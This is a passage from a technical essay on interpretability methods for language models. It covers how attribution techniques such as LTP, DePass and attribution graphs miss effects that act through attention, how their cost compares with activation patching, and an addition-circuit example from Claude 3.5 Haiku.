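The attention column matters for the best-known circuits. For example, a method that takes attention patterns as given would understate the role of the S-Inhibition Heads. Ameisen and colleagues ran into the same limit on a prompt asking for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group". In their graph, "National" had almost no influence, and they suspect that the word acts mainly by changing attention. Their interventions on features also held attention patterns fixed, so the interventions and the graphs could agree while both missed such effects.

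LTP's approximation doesn't fully solve this. Its credit for attending to position $j$ is proportional to

$$A_{ij}\,(v_j - \mu_i)$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector at that position and $\mu_i$ is the head's average value vector, weighted by attention. If a head puts all its attention on one position, $\mu_i$ equals $v_j$ and the credit is zero. With two positions whose value vectors contribute 1 and 0 to the answer, the first gets a factor of 0.25 when attention is evenly split but only about 0.01 when the head puts 99% of its attention there. An induction head that attends confidently to the right word would therefore pass little credit to the previous-token head that told it where to look. Elhage and colleagues had warned of this problem for gradient methods in general. Chen and colleagues' fixed third avoids it, but a head's query gets that third whether or not changing the query would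 have moved the attention.

Frozen steps also can't change when a component is removed, so the methods overlook dormant backup heads and can predict damage that the real model would repair. They barely detect entropy neurons either. Retraining models without LayerNorm would remove the gap in the last column, but their attention patterns would still depend on the residual stream.

### The case for using them anyway

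The main argument for these methods is cost. Llama 7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, so patching every neuron once would take about 350,000 runs for a single prompt. Jantsch and colleagues timed three methods on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Prompts | LTP | Activation patching | DePass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual prompts | 5 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Questions about a passage of text | 129 seconds | 5,371 seconds | 5,452 seconds |

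DePass was as slow as patching, probably because it carries a separate copy of the stream for every piece. LTP needs a lot of memory to store the activations. Attribution graphs need a transcoder, which takes a lot of compute to train but can then be reused for any number of prompts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) provides software for building these graphs on popular open models.

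Defenders also don't claim that the credits replace interventions. Ameisen and colleagues use their graphs mostly to form hypotheses, and Chen and colleagues describe contribution as a complement to intervention. LTP's errors are easier to accept when its credits are used to choose which heads to test. An analyst who patched only its top 20 heads on the name prompts would find 14 of the 20 most important ones after testing 2% of the heads. The remaining risk is that analysts never test a component because the method can't credit it.

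For the prompt "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attribution graph suggested that one route works out the last digit of the sum and another its approximate size. Ameisen and colleagues tested this hypothesis by reversing the features for numbers ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The answer was still about the right size, but it had the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for numbers ending in 9 should then have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.
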